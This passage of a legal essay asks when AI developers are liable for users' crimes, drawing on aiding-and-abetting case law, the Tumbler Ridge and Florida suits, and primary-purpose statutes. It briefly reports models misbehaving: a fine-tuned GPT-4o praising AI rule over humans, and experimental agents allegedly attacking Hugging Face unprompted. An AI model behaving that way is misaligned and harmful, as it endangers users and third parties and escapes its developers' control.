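OpenAI did intend part of this ability. IT Brief UK reports that the company trained GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, to identify software vulnerabilities. OpenAI gave the model a "High" rating for cybersecurity, although it did not have definitive evidence that the model could automate attacks. This was the first such rating under its Preparedness Framework, the company's system for grading dangerous abilities. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also delayed full access through its programming interface, which would have let customers automate their use of the model at scale.

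A company that trains a model to find flaws is, for that skill, in the first version of the hospital case. The aim can still be innocent, because a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" may come from someone who plans to fix them, as OpenAI points out.

OpenAI had also expected the ability to grow. When it released an earlier model, GPT-5.2-Codex, it said that the model did not reach the "High" level but that it was planning the release "with future capability growth in mind". GPT-5.3-Codex then reached that level. OpenAI had correctly predicted which kind of ability would grow, without giving a date.

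Other developers and governments keep similar lists. Anthropic's system card has separate assessments for hacking, chemical and biological weapons, and the automation of research, and distinguishes known weapons from new ones. The AI Security Institute has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023. In 2024, Snell and colleagues named planning, deception, biological risk and malicious software as abilities that might emerge in future models.

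A list of dangers is weak evidence of foresight by itself, because a cautious company will list and test for many things that never happen. The evidence is much stronger if the company also has test scores that keep rising over several generations of models, as Anthropic had for smart contracts.

Biology raises a similar problem. In the system card for Mythos 5, a later model, Anthropic reports state-of-the-art results in life sciences research, along with coding and other subjects. A company that wants its model to help biologists intends the model to have some of the knowledge that a maker of biological weapons would also need, even if the company hopes that only biologists will use it.

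A developer's aims can also change from one model to the next. By the time of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's programme for defenders let security teams apply for access at three levels, and Anthropic promised them new models as they came out. Whatever Anthropic aimed at when it trained Mythos Preview, it was by then supplying models for security work, so it could hardly describe the security skills of later models as an unwanted by-product.

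### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Researchers have been more surprised by models' tendencies, meaning what they are inclined to do, than by capabilities such as hacking, meaning what they can do if a user asks. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. They then asked it a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. In about a fifth of its answers, the fine-tuned model gave malicious advice, praised the idea of AI ruling over humans, or was hostile in some other way, whereas the original model did none of this.

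The flawed code alone did not cause the change. When Betley and colleagues changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class, the model learned to write the same code but did not become hostile. The training had apparently taught the first model something about what kind of assistant it was. It gained no new ability to do harm, since GPT-4o could already have written every one of those answers. A developer who fine-tuned a model on bad code in 2024 would have had little reason to expect general hostility, but one who did so after the paper came out would have been warned.

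A model's harmful capabilities can also increase while its harmful tendencies decrease. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview to be the best-aligned model it had trained, meaning roughly that it behaved as the company wanted more reliably than any earlier model. It was also by far the best at hacking, and Anthropic warned that its rare misbehaviour could be more serious for that reason. Safeguards such as refusal training mostly affect tendencies. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as those to steal passwords.

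In the hospital case, the model contributed only skill to the stranger's malicious attack, so a plaintiff needs to ask what the company knew about that skill. The design-purpose tests would fit even less well if a model attacked a hospital without anyone telling it to, because they concern liability for another person's wrong and no other person would have committed one.

### Placing real abilities in the four versions

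In the four versions of the hospital case, the company aimed at the capability, foresaw it, discovered it before release, or never knew about it. Real examples often fit more than one version, depending on how precisely one describes the capability.

| Ability or tendency | Where it fits | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws (GPT-5.3-Codex) | Aimed at | OpenAI stated that it trained the model to do this |
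| Turning flaws into working attacks (Mythos Preview) | Kind foreseen, strength discovered before release | Rising scores in earlier models, then a leap in internal tests |
| One particular attack on V8 (Mythos Preview) | Probably unknown at the time of the limited release | Experts had dismissed the method as too complex |
| General hostility after training on insecure code (GPT-4o) | Discovered in testing | Betley and colleagues' experiment |

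The attack on V8 comes from the test with 41 flaws. Seunghyun Lee, who helped create the test, had privately discussed the same plan with another specialist, but they quickly dropped it as too complicated. Mythos Preview carried it out without any public description of the technique. Presumably nobody at Anthropic had predicted that attack either, though the company already knew the model could attack browsers.

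Whether an ability looks foreseeable can therefore depend on how broadly each side describes it. The company's lawyers will prefer a narrow description, such as a new way of exploiting one flaw in one program, because nobody foresees anything that specific. The hospital's lawyers will be tempted to call it "misuse", which everybody foresees. The fairest description is probably the one developers use when they test their own models. They test whether a model can break into networks, which is also what the hospital is complaining about.

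At that level, the fourth version could mean either that a company didn't know its own model could break into networks or that it had no reason to think so. A company may not know because it tested badly, or because the model did worse in the tests than it does for a skilled attacker. That could still happen to a careful developer. But since April 2026 at the latest, a company that trains a powerful coding model has had good reason to think the model might be able to break into networks, and a company that didn't check would have to explain why.

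## Does releasing a model after finding a danger count as intent?

Releasing a model that can break into networks does not usually count as intending a break-in, even if the developer knew about the ability and expected some users to misuse it. Outside copyright, American law sometimes treats knowledge as intent, so the *Cox* majority's narrow rule does not necessarily defeat the hospital's claim. But the knowledge generally has to concern a particular crime or customer. A developer that keeps serving a user it knows is attacking a hospital faces far more legal risk than one that only learned from pre-launch tests that its model could break into networks.

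### Near-certain consequences

American courts often rely on the Restatements, summaries of judge-made law from the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and professors. Under section 8A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, people intend a consequence if they want it or believe it is substantially certain to result from their act. In the standard illustration, a man throws a bomb into an office to kill one person, knowing that a stenographer is also in the room. He doesn't want to injure the stenographer, but in law he intends to. If her injury were less probable, he would be reckless, and if it were only a risk, he would be negligent.

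The hospital's lawyers could try to apply this rule to a large developer. Suppose a million people use a model, and each independently has a one in 100,000 chance of attacking a network with it this year. The developer should expect about ten attacks. The chance of no attacks is 0.99999 raised to the millionth power, or about one in 22,000. The developer can therefore be practically certain that there will be an attack, even though any given user almost certainly won't commit one.

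This argument would apply equally to a car manufacturer, which knows that somebody will drive one of its cars drunk. It would also make intent depend on sales, so that a company could come to intend crimes simply by attracting more customers. The Restatement (Third) of Torts avoids this result in a comment that would limit the rule to harm to a particular victim, or to someone in a small class of possible victims in a localised area, and a country's hospitals are too numerous and spread out to be such a class.

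Section 8A also leaves a gap, because the stranger committed the attack and the company only helped. Under the law of aiding and abetting, set out in section 876(b) of the Restatement (Second), a person is liable for another's wrong if they know the other's conduct is wrongful and give it substantial assistance or encouragement.

Lawyers disagree about whether knowledge is enough to make someone liable for aiding a wrong. Boyden (2025), a law professor at Marquette University, argued in a brief to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Cox* that civil aiding and abetting requires only knowledge. Justice Sotomayor, in her separate opinion in the same case, required an intent to help the wrong succeed but would sometimes infer that intent from knowledge. Her example is someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot someone with it. A court could find that he intentionally aided the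 shooting even if he didn't want anybody shot.

The two views lead to the same result in that example, but they differ more when a supplier knows about a customer's wrongdoing and doesn't care. Boyden would hold the supplier liable if its help was substantial. For Justice Sotomayor, indifference is not enough, and a court must ask whether the supplier's knowledge was specific enough to show intent.

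### Sugar and morphine

Criminal courts faced a similar question about people who supplied bootleggers. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), prosecutors charged sellers of sugar, yeast and cans in upstate New York with joining their customers' conspiracy to make illegal spirits. Some of the sellers may well have known what the customers were making. The appeals court overturned the convictions. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a seller must promote the venture and "make it his own, have a stake in its outcome", which takes more than a normal sale to a known lawbreaker.

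The Supreme Court affirmed on a narrower ground. Even if the sellers knew that individual customers ran illegal stills, no one had proved that they knew of a conspiracy, and a seller cannot join an agreement he doesn't know about.

Three years later, the Supreme Court upheld a supplier's conviction in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States*. The company sold drugs by mail, and for several years it supplied morphine to a small-town doctor in South Carolina who was illegally passing it on to addicts. By the end it was sending him 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, enough for about 400 ordinary doses a day. The federal narcotics bureau had warned the company that convicted doctors were using it as a source, and that an average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. The company kept selling in bulk and offering discounts for large orders.

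Justice Rutledge gave two main reasons for treating morphine differently from sugar. Anyone could buy sugar, but the law tightly restricted morphine because of the harm it can do, so a seller could infer much more about the buyer from an enormous order of morphine. Direct Sales had also stimulated the doctor's purchases over a long period and profited from them. This went beyond indifference and amounted to "informed and interested cooperation".

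A general-purpose model is like sugar in that almost everyone buys it for ordinary reasons. A model's ability to break into networks is more like morphine, at least when the developer has judged that ability too dangerous for general release, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. But Congress restricted morphine, whereas Anthropic's restriction was voluntary. If a court treated voluntary caution as proof that the model was dangerous, a careful company would be worse off than a competitor that released an equally capable model to everyone.

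The comparison with the doctor's orders is more useful. An account that runs intrusion attempts against thousands of addresses a night stands out as clearly as an order for 5,000 tablets, and a developer that responded by offering the customer a volume discount would look a lot like Direct Sales. Both decisions concerned conspiracy, which requires an agreement, but judges also use them in aiding-and-abetting cases, where no agreement is needed, to decide when a supplier has gone beyond ordinary trade.

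### A nightclub and a border

In two recent cases, the Supreme Court has applied these ideas to businesses that serve the general public. *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose after a gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub on behalf of ISIS. One victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal law against aiding terrorism. The family alleged that the companies knew ISIS was using their platforms to recruit and raise money, did too little to remove its accounts, and recommended its posts to users.

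The justices unanimously ruled for the companies. The family had not alleged that ISIS received special treatment, since the algorithms recommended its posts the same way as anyone else's. The connection to the attack was also remote, because nobody claimed the gunman had used the platforms to plan it. Justice Thomas compared the platforms to mobile phones and email, which criminals also use.

Two points in his opinion could help the hospital. He wrote that a plaintiff who can show more knowledge may need to show less assistance, and vice versa. He also suggested, citing *Direct Sales*, that a business might be liable if it sold "such dangerous wares" to terrorists that an attack was foreseeable. The platforms gave the nightclub gunman no direct help, but the model in the hospital case found the way into the network. The hospital would therefore have much stronger evidence of assistance,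 though its evidence of what the company knew might be no better.

In *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers over cartel violence. A federal law blocks most suits over the criminal use of guns, with an exception that would have applied if the manufacturers had aided illegal sales. Mexico alleged that they kept supplying wholesalers despite knowing that some dealers down the supply chain sold to traffickers.

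Justice Kagan, again writing for a unanimous Court, had little doubt that some illegal sales took place and that the manufacturers knew it. But Mexico had not identified any particular sale that the manufacturers assisted. Because it accused the industry in general, it needed evidence of "pervasive, systemic, and culpable assistance". In her *Cox* opinion, Justice Sotomayor listed the gaps in Mexico's case: the manufacturers had not treated lawbreakers differently from other buyers, they did not control the wholesalers, and Mexico had not plausibly alleged that they knew which dealers were supplying the cartels.

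Mexico also complained about the design of some guns, including military-style rifles and pistols with Spanish names that appealed to cartel members. Justice Kagan replied that many law-abiding people like the same guns. That reasoning would also protect a developer whose model is popular with both criminals and security consultants.

Neither decision binds a state court hearing the hospital's claim, because both interpreted federal statutes. They may still persuade it, since the justices drew heavily on the common law. A California appeals court had earlier taken a similar position in *Casey v. U.S. Bank* (2005), holding that a bank can aid a customer's wrong through ordinary transactions, but only if it actually knew it was helping with that specific wrong.

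### What the company knew about the attack

Justice Sotomayor applied the same principles to Cox. After three infringement notices about a family's internet connection, Cox might be substantially certain that somebody would infringe over that connection again, but it would not know who. She concluded that Cox could not have intended to help an infringer it couldn't identify. The infringer was even harder to identify when a connection served a university or a smaller internet provider with thousands of customers.

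This is not entirely convincing. If a man leaves a loaded gun in a house, certain that someone there will use it to commit murder, not knowing which resident will do it is little excuse. Cotropia and Gibson offer a better reason for excusing Cox, which is that it could not pick out the infringing uses and stop only those. The developer of a hosted model, by contrast, may be able to see the attack itself. It might know the user only by a false name and a stolen credit card number, but it knows what it is helping the user do if it can read the instructions.

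In the hospital case, the company might have known only that its model could break into networks, because testers had reported this before launch. It would then have known even less than the gun manufacturers, who knew that illegal sales were taking place. The test report could support a claim that the company was negligent in releasing the model without better safeguards, but hardly a claim that it meant to help the stranger.

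Suppose instead that the company's monthly monitoring report estimated that several dozen users were breaking into networks, but staff could not tell them apart from consultants hired by the network owners. This resembles *Smith & Wesson*, and the hospital would need evidence that the company did more than continue to serve these users. For example, it could show that the company moved the suspicious accounts to a version with weaker filters because those accounts spent a lot of money. Without such evidence, the report might at most show recklessness, which can justify punitive damages in many states but generally doesn't make anyone an aider and abettor.

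The hospital would have a strong claim if an analyst at the company had seen this user directing the model against the hospital's network and left the account open. The company would then know about the attack, its target, and the model's large part in it. A jury could hold the company liable for aiding and abetting, whether the court required only knowledge or also intent, which the jury could infer from that knowledge. Prosecutors might consider charges too, though they would have to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt.

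Timing could still defeat that claim. If an automated system raised an alert at 2 a.m., the attack ended at 4 a.m. and the analyst read the alert at 9 a.m., nobody at the company knew in time to stop the model from helping. Courts generally attribute an employee's knowledge to the employer, but neither a monitoring program nor the model is an employee, even though the model processed every instruction the stranger typed. A company that designed its monitoring system so that nobody would read urgent alerts would be harder to excuse.

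A developer that publishes its weights will almost never have such specific knowledge, because it does not see what users do. It might learn of an attack from the news, but it would have no user account to close.

### Tumbler Ridge

The best-documented accusation that an AI company aided a user's crime concerns a mass shooting. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two relatives at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then shot dead six people at a school and killed herself. In April, seven families sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in federal court in California. Their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), says the claims include aiding and abetting as well as negligence, wrongful death and product liability.

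The families allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning". A specialised team allegedly judged the threat credible and specific, and urged the company's leaders to tell the police. The leaders allegedly refused and closed the account instead. The shooter then opened a second account and, the families say, continued the same conversations without any response from the company. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police, and Altman has apologised.

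If the allegations are true, OpenAI knew much more about this user than Cox knew about its subscribers. The families will find it harder to show assistance, because failing to call the police is an omission and closing an account hinders its owner. The aiding and abetting claim therefore depends mainly on whether ChatGPT gave substantial help through the second account and whether anyone at OpenAI realised who was using that account. The negligence claim does not face either problem in the same form, because it can rest directly on OpenAI's decision to stay silent.

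More victims and relatives sued in September. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that they made similar claims and also alleged that executives responsible for public relations had overruled the safety team. The province is suing too, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

OpenAI responded that month with dozens of motions to dismiss. It argued that the cases belong in British Columbia because the witnesses and records are there and the province's laws and institutions are at issue (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). A judge could accept that argument without deciding whether OpenAI aided anyone. The court had apparently not ruled by early December.

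### A criminal investigation in Florida

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026 over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) reports his allegation that the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, asked ChatGPT what gun and ammunition to use and when the campus would be busiest. His announcement relies on a state law under which a person who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it.

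Advice about when to find the most people on campus could plainly count as assistance. But Florida's standard jury instructions also require a conscious intent that the crime take place, and it is hard to say whose intent that would be. A human adviser might have understood what the questions were leading to, but ChatGPT gave the answers, and nobody has suggested that an OpenAI employee was reading the conversation. Prosecutors would have to show that the company's own staff had a guilty state of mind, or persuade a court to attribute something in the model to the company, which would be a large step in criminal law.

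Fortune reports that the state has subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on threats and on reporting crimes. Those documents might show that OpenAI expected conversations like Ikner's, which is different from knowing about that one. OpenAI denies responsibility. It said in June that its models had repeatedly encouraged the people in this and another Florida case to seek real-world support (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*).

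That month Florida also brought a civil suit with ten counts. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists claims including negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and deceptive practices. None of these depends on whether OpenAI wanted to help a gunman. The criminal matter was still under investigation then, and Florida had apparently charged only the accused gunman.

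In a stalking case filed in California the same April, an unnamed woman alleges that ChatGPT helped her former partner write fake psychological reports about her. OpenAI's safety system had allegedly flagged him earlier for "mass casualty weapons", and a human reviewer then restored his account. Restoring the account would suit an aiding claim because it is an act, which the Tumbler Ridge families largely lack. But the flag concerned weapons, not stalking, so the reviewer may have known nothing about the wrong she is suing over. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* lists her claims as negligence, design defect, failure to warn and unfair competition. If he regains access and harasses her again, her complaint will have given OpenAI notice of who he is and what he is accused of doing.

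### Choosing not to know

If specific knowledge creates liability, a company might prefer to avoid acquiring it. The Supreme Court addressed this incentive in a patent case, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, copied everything but the cosmetic features of a deep fryer made by the French company SEB, and its copies were to be sold in the United States. It had bought the SEB fryer abroad, where the product carried no American patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's fryer, and he missed SEB's patent.

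The justices held that inducing patent infringement requires knowledge that the induced acts infringe, but that wilful blindness counts as knowledge. A defendant is wilfully blind if he believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Pentalpha met both conditions. Recklessness (merely knowing of a serious risk) and negligence (not knowing of a risk one should have known of) are not enough for inducement.

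A developer would also meet both conditions if its managers thought their model could probably break into networks and cancelled the test so that there would be no report. But a court would then treat the developer as knowing only that the model could break into networks, because that is all the test would have revealed. That knowledge doesn't prove intent to help an attacker, so proving wilful blindness to it wouldn't either. The doctrine would help the hospital much more if the company had strong reason to suspect this particular customer and stopped monitoring his account.

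On intent, developers therefore have less reason to fear testing than they might think. If courts treated a bad test result as proof of intent, a company could protect itself by running fewer or easier tests, and the doctrine of wilful blindness would apply only to companies that left evidence of their reasons. If a bad result never had any legal effect, a company could discover that its model was dangerous, file the report and release the model unchanged. The law of intent is now much closer to giving bad results no effect than to treating them as proof.

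The conflict is sharper for monitoring. The Tumbler Ridge families can allege that OpenAI had eight months' warning only because it had built a system to look for threats and employed people to review them. Without that system and those reviewers, the aiding and abetting claim would be weaker still. Evidence law addresses a related problem by barring plaintiffs from proving fault with repairs made after an accident, so that companies are not afraid to make repairs. That protection does not cover tests or warnings that came before the accident.

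A company's public warnings can also be strong evidence that it foresaw a danger, which gives companies another reason to stay quiet. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI because the company's experimental agents had attacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face in July. No user had asked for the attack, so the state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance instead of aiding and abetting. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models "it knew to be dangerous", and points out that the company had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

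Laws that require published risk assessments make it harder for developers to avoid creating evidence by never assessing their models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of those assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

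The attack on the hospital might still fall outside SB 53, which defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers cyberattacks only when a model acts without meaningful human oversight, and the stranger was directing this one. The developer also writes its own framework, including the thresholds for when a capability is serious enough to require action.

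SB 53 also does not give the hospital a right to sue, or settle what a frank assessment proves in court. If the company publishes a finding that its model can break into networks and then releases it, the hospital can easily prove that the company knew what the model could do. The hospital still has to prove that the company intended to help the stranger, or bring a claim that does not require intent.

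## Do American statutes that ask about a product's primary purpose reach further?

Primary-purpose statutes reach further than the *Cox* rule in some ways, but they seldom reach a general-purpose model. A seller can break these laws without knowing about any particular customer's wrongdoing, and under the law on copy protection, a customer's lawful reason for using the tool is no defence. But the forbidden function must still be the main function of the product or of some part of it. An app built to imitate one singer easily meets that requirement, while the general audio model underneath it almost never does.

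### Any part will do

Section 1201 of the federal copyright statutes bans a tool for getting past copy protection if it meets any one of three conditions, which concern its design, its lack of other commercial uses and its marketing. A company can therefore change its advertising and still lose because of how its engineers built the tool. All three conditions also apply to any "component, or part thereof", words that have no equivalent in the Betamax rule.

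The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on those words to decide a case about DVD copying, *321 Studios v. Metro Goldwyn Mayer Studios, Inc.* (2004). Film companies scrambled many of their DVDs with a system called CSS, and licensed players carried keys to unscramble them. 321 Studios sold a program that used one of those keys without a licence. The company argued that its customers were backing up discs they had bought, or copying films whose copyright had expired, and that unlocking CSS was only one of the program's features.

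Judge Susan Illston ruled for the film companies. Nobody disputed that one part of the software existed solely to get past CSS, and because the ban covers parts, that was enough to meet the design condition. She left the question of other commercial uses for a jury, since neither side had offered much evidence about them. The marketing condition was also met, because 321 did not deny marketing the software for getting past CSS. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that she gave 321 seven days to remove the offending part or stop selling the program.

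If the statute had not mentioned parts, 321 could have argued that it designed the program as a whole to copy DVDs, and the design condition would have been much harder to prove. The judge in the NVIDIA case had to decide for himself to examine only the scripts, but here Congress had already decided that a part could be judged on its own.

Judge Illston also held that it made no difference whether customers copied the films lawfully, so making a lawful backup of a scrambled disc would not help the seller. Other commercial uses can help only if they do not involve circumvention, as when a customer copies an unscrambled disc.

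*RealNetworks, Inc. v. DVD Copy Control Ass'n*, a 2009 decision of the same court, reached the same result even though RealNetworks had a licence to use CSS. Its program saved films to a hard drive for viewing without the disc. Judge Marilyn Patel found that the film companies were likely to win and kept the program off the market. She wrote that the Betamax reasoning "has no application to DMCA claims", meaning claims under the 1998 Act that created the ban. Selling a tool for making personal backups was still illegal, even though a customer might well be entitled to make one.

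Some discs also carried deliberate errors that disrupted copying software. RealNetworks said that its program merely handled errors, as other software does. Judge Patel replied that liability depends on "the product's function and not the designer's motivation". But she also relied on what RealNetworks had admitted about its original plan, and on the year or more that its engineers had spent making sure one version of the program never ran into the errors. Her reasoning is consistent if "motivation" means why the engineers wanted the feature, such as to help people whose discs get scratched, and what they built it to do is still relevant.

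### Martini olives and water pipes

The federal wiretapping law, with its simpler "primarily useful" test, has no separate wording for parts, but it does make it a crime to advertise any device, even an ordinary one, for secret interception. A shop that promoted ordinary baby monitors as a way to spy on the neighbours could break the law. The law also covers software. In 2014 the seller of StealthGenie, an app that secretly intercepted calls and messages on other people's phones, pleaded guilty to selling and advertising an interception device, and a federal court fined him $500,000.

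The Supreme Court has explained words like "designed" most fully in cases about drug paraphernalia. The village of Hoffman Estates, Illinois, required shops to get a licence before selling anything "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". A shop called Flipside argued that this wording was too vague, but the Court upheld the rule in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982). Justice Marshall wrote that an item is "designed" for drugs if people principally use it with drugs because of objective features that the manufacturer gave it. An ordinary tobacco pipe does not qualify, even if a particular customer fills it with cannabis. The word "marketed", by contrast, depended on the retailer's intent, and displaying pipes next to magazines about drugs could help to show that intent.

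The federal paraphernalia law covers items "primarily intended or designed for use" with illegal drugs. In *Posters 'N' Things v. United States* (1994), Justice Blackmun wrote for the Supreme Court that the phrase describes an item's likely use by customers in general. An Iowa business that sold bongs, scales and powders for diluting drugs had argued that "intended" referred to somebody's state of mind. Scales and powders have many lawful uses, so Congress had listed evidence for courts to consider, including the instructions, the advertising, how the shop displayed the item, the item's share of the shop's sales and whether the seller was a legitimate supplier of similar goods.

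The government still had to prove that the seller knew its customers were likely to use the items with drugs, but not that it knew what any one customer was planning. This is a much easier standard than the one Mexico faced when it sued the gun manufacturers, who knew that illegal sales were happening but not which dealers were responsible. The easier standard helps prosecutors less than it seems to, because general knowledge matters only once the item itself qualifies as paraphernalia. By then the prosecution has shown that the item is mainly used with drugs, so the seller's general knowledge covers most of its customers.

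An objective reading can help either the prosecution or the defense. A company that thinks of its bongs as vases can still be guilty if it knows how people use them. The "designed" test does not reach a company whose product looks and works like an ordinary pipe, even if the company privately hopes people will misuse it.

### The objective features of a trained model

A judge can look at a bong and form a view about what it is for. The weights of a general-purpose model are billions of numbers, and a judge would learn almost nothing about the model's purpose by looking at them. The judge would instead have to rely on evidence about the developer's choices and the model's behavior.

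The developer's choices include the training data, the behaviour it rewarded, any standing instructions, the safeguards and the software it connected to the model. These choices come closest to what Justice Marshall called features designed by the manufacturer. In the first version of the hospital case, the company rewarded its model for breaking into practice networks, so a court could fairly call the resulting skill a designed feature. In the other three versions, the skill came with general programming ability. The company could argue that it had designed the model to write software, and that the model's skill at intrusion was no more a designed feature than a tobacco pipe's ability to hold cannabis.

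Justice Blackmun's test avoids that difficulty, because a product's likely use does not depend on whether anyone planned it. The developer of a hosted model has far better evidence of use than a pipe shop, since it can examine a sample of its users' requests. But most of those requests would concern tasks such as spreadsheets and school essays. If 0.009% of uses are harmful, as in the earlier hypothetical, the likely use by customers in general is lawful. The hospital therefore loses under Blackmun's test because most people use the model for something else, and it loses under the other reading because nobody designed the ability.

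Even in the first version, the hospital would have trouble meeting the "primarily" requirement. A model that a company trained for intrusion and sold only for intrusion might qualify, depending on who bought it. A company that sold to anyone who paid in cryptocurrency would look more like a head shop, but if it checked that its customers were security firms testing their clients' networks, it would resemble the legitimate suppliers Congress had in mind in the paraphernalia law.

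The hospital also has no statute of this kind to sue under. The main federal computer-crime law punishes people who break into computers, and people who traffic in passwords with intent to defraud, but it has no general ban on tools for breaking in. If Congress passed one that copied the wording of section 1201, including "component, or part thereof", the hospital's lawyers would argue that the model's skill at intrusion is a part of the model.

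They would probably fail, because 321 could remove its unlocking code and sell the rest, while a developer can't remove a model's skill at intrusion separately from its skill at programming. The wording would work better against things a developer adds to a model, such as a plug-in for scanning other people's networks or standing instructions for extorting money. It would also cover some fine-tuned versions, because people who fine-tune a model often distribute only a small file of changes to its weights. That file does nothing without the original model, but a court could judge it by itself.

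### Tennessee's law on voices

The Tennessee General Assembly's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (2024), known as the ELVIS Act, has been in force since 1 July 2024. It makes a person liable for publishing someone's voice or likeness while knowing that the individual has not authorised it. It also makes a person liable for making available, with the same knowledge, software whose "primary purpose or function" is producing a "particular, identifiable individual's photograph, voice, or likeness".

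The words "or function" favour plaintiffs. If a program does little except sing in one woman's voice, she does not have to show why anyone wrote it. The word "primary" still requires comparing that function with everything else the program does.

Law firms have disagreed about how far the clause goes. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) read it as aimed at those responsible for any AI model or platform that lets users create AI-generated audio tracks. That reading is hard to reconcile with the Act as passed, which includes the words "particular, identifiable" that were missing from the version the firm quoted. A general audio model can imitate many people, so producing one particular person's voice is hardly its primary function. Wilson Sonsini quoted the enacted words and said it remained to be seen how courts would interpret "primary purpose or function".

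These statutes apparently have not reached further yet. Orrick, a firm that tracks state AI laws, still lists Tennessee's clause on tools alongside laws from 2026, but no known decision interprets it. Right of Publicity Roadmap, a website on state laws about names and likenesses, calls Tennessee's 2024 changes a significant expansion because the state's earlier statute mostly covered advertising, merchandise and fundraising. The new liability for tools is not limited to those areas, although the Act exempts constitutionally protected uses such as news reporting and parody.

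### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would create a similar right nationwide, but it is not law. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). No later vote is known, and the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

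The bill's drafters borrowed the three conditions from section 1201. The bill would ban making available a product or service that is "primarily designed" to produce unauthorised digital replicas, has only limited commercially significant uses beyond producing them, or is promoted as designed for that purpose. A digital replica is a highly realistic computer-generated version of a person's voice or appearance.

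The bill is narrower than section 1201, on which it is modeled, in two ways. The replicas must be of a "specifically identified individual", much as in Tennessee, and the bill covers a "product or service" without mentioning components or parts. Suppose a general audio service included a button for imitating one famous singer. Under section 1201's wording, she could base her claim on the button alone, but under the bill the company would answer that the product is the whole service, which also transcribes meetings and reads books aloud. A judge might still treat the button as a separate service, though the bill's text gives less support for that reading.

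The seller would also be liable only if it actually knew that its product fell under the ban or deliberately avoided finding out. A company that is not an online service would escape liability if it withdrew the product as soon as feasible after finding out. Otherwise it would owe $25,000 per product, or the singer's losses plus its own profits if that was more. A notice saying that the voices are unauthorised or AI-generated would not be a defence.

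The bill has an express safe harbour for tools that meet none of the three conditions. Supplying such a tool would not by itself make anyone directly or secondarily liable under the bill for users' replicas.

Tennessee's law would remain in force because the bill would preserve state claims that existed on 2 January 2025 against suppliers of products "capable of producing" digital replicas. The bill could override stricter state laws passed after that date, at least for replicas in songs, films and other expressive works.

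### Three voice tools

The table below compares a dedicated voice-cloning app, a general audio model, and a version of that model fine-tuned on one singer's recordings. The app has two rows because the result depends on whether its maker or its users choose the voices. The table assumes that the singer has not agreed and that the supplier knows this.

| Tool | ELVIS Act | NO FAKES Act, if passed |
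|---|---|---|
| App with a built-in voice of one named singer | Covered | Covered |
| App that clones any voice a user uploads | Doubtful | Doubtful, unless promoted with a named person |
| General audio model | Not covered | Not covered, unless promoted that way |
| Model fine-tuned on one singer | Covered | Covered |

A model fine-tuned to imitate one singer is the clearest case of a primary purpose. Its maker chose the singer, collected her songs and trained the model until it sounded like her. Even a judge who couldn't interpret the model's weights could compare the training recordings with the output and hear the same voice in both.

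The second row shows a weakness in both texts. An app that clones any voice from an uploaded recording has no other function, and its maker may know that many users don't have permission. But no individual is specifically identified until a user picks one. A plaintiff could argue that "particular" only requires each output to imitate a real, recognisable person, a reasonable reading of a law that Tennessee passed to protect musicians. The maker would reply that it does not know whose voice anyone will upload or whether that person has agreed.

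The bill would cover the general audio model only through its marketing. If the developer advertised it as a way to make songs in a named singer's voice, the marketing condition could apply despite the model's other uses, as happened with MiniMax's superheroes under the inducement test. An advertisement offering to clone "any celebrity" might not be enough, since it identifies no particular person. On this point, the bill would protect developers more than *Grokster* does against copyright claims.

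### Is the general model the right thing to leave out?

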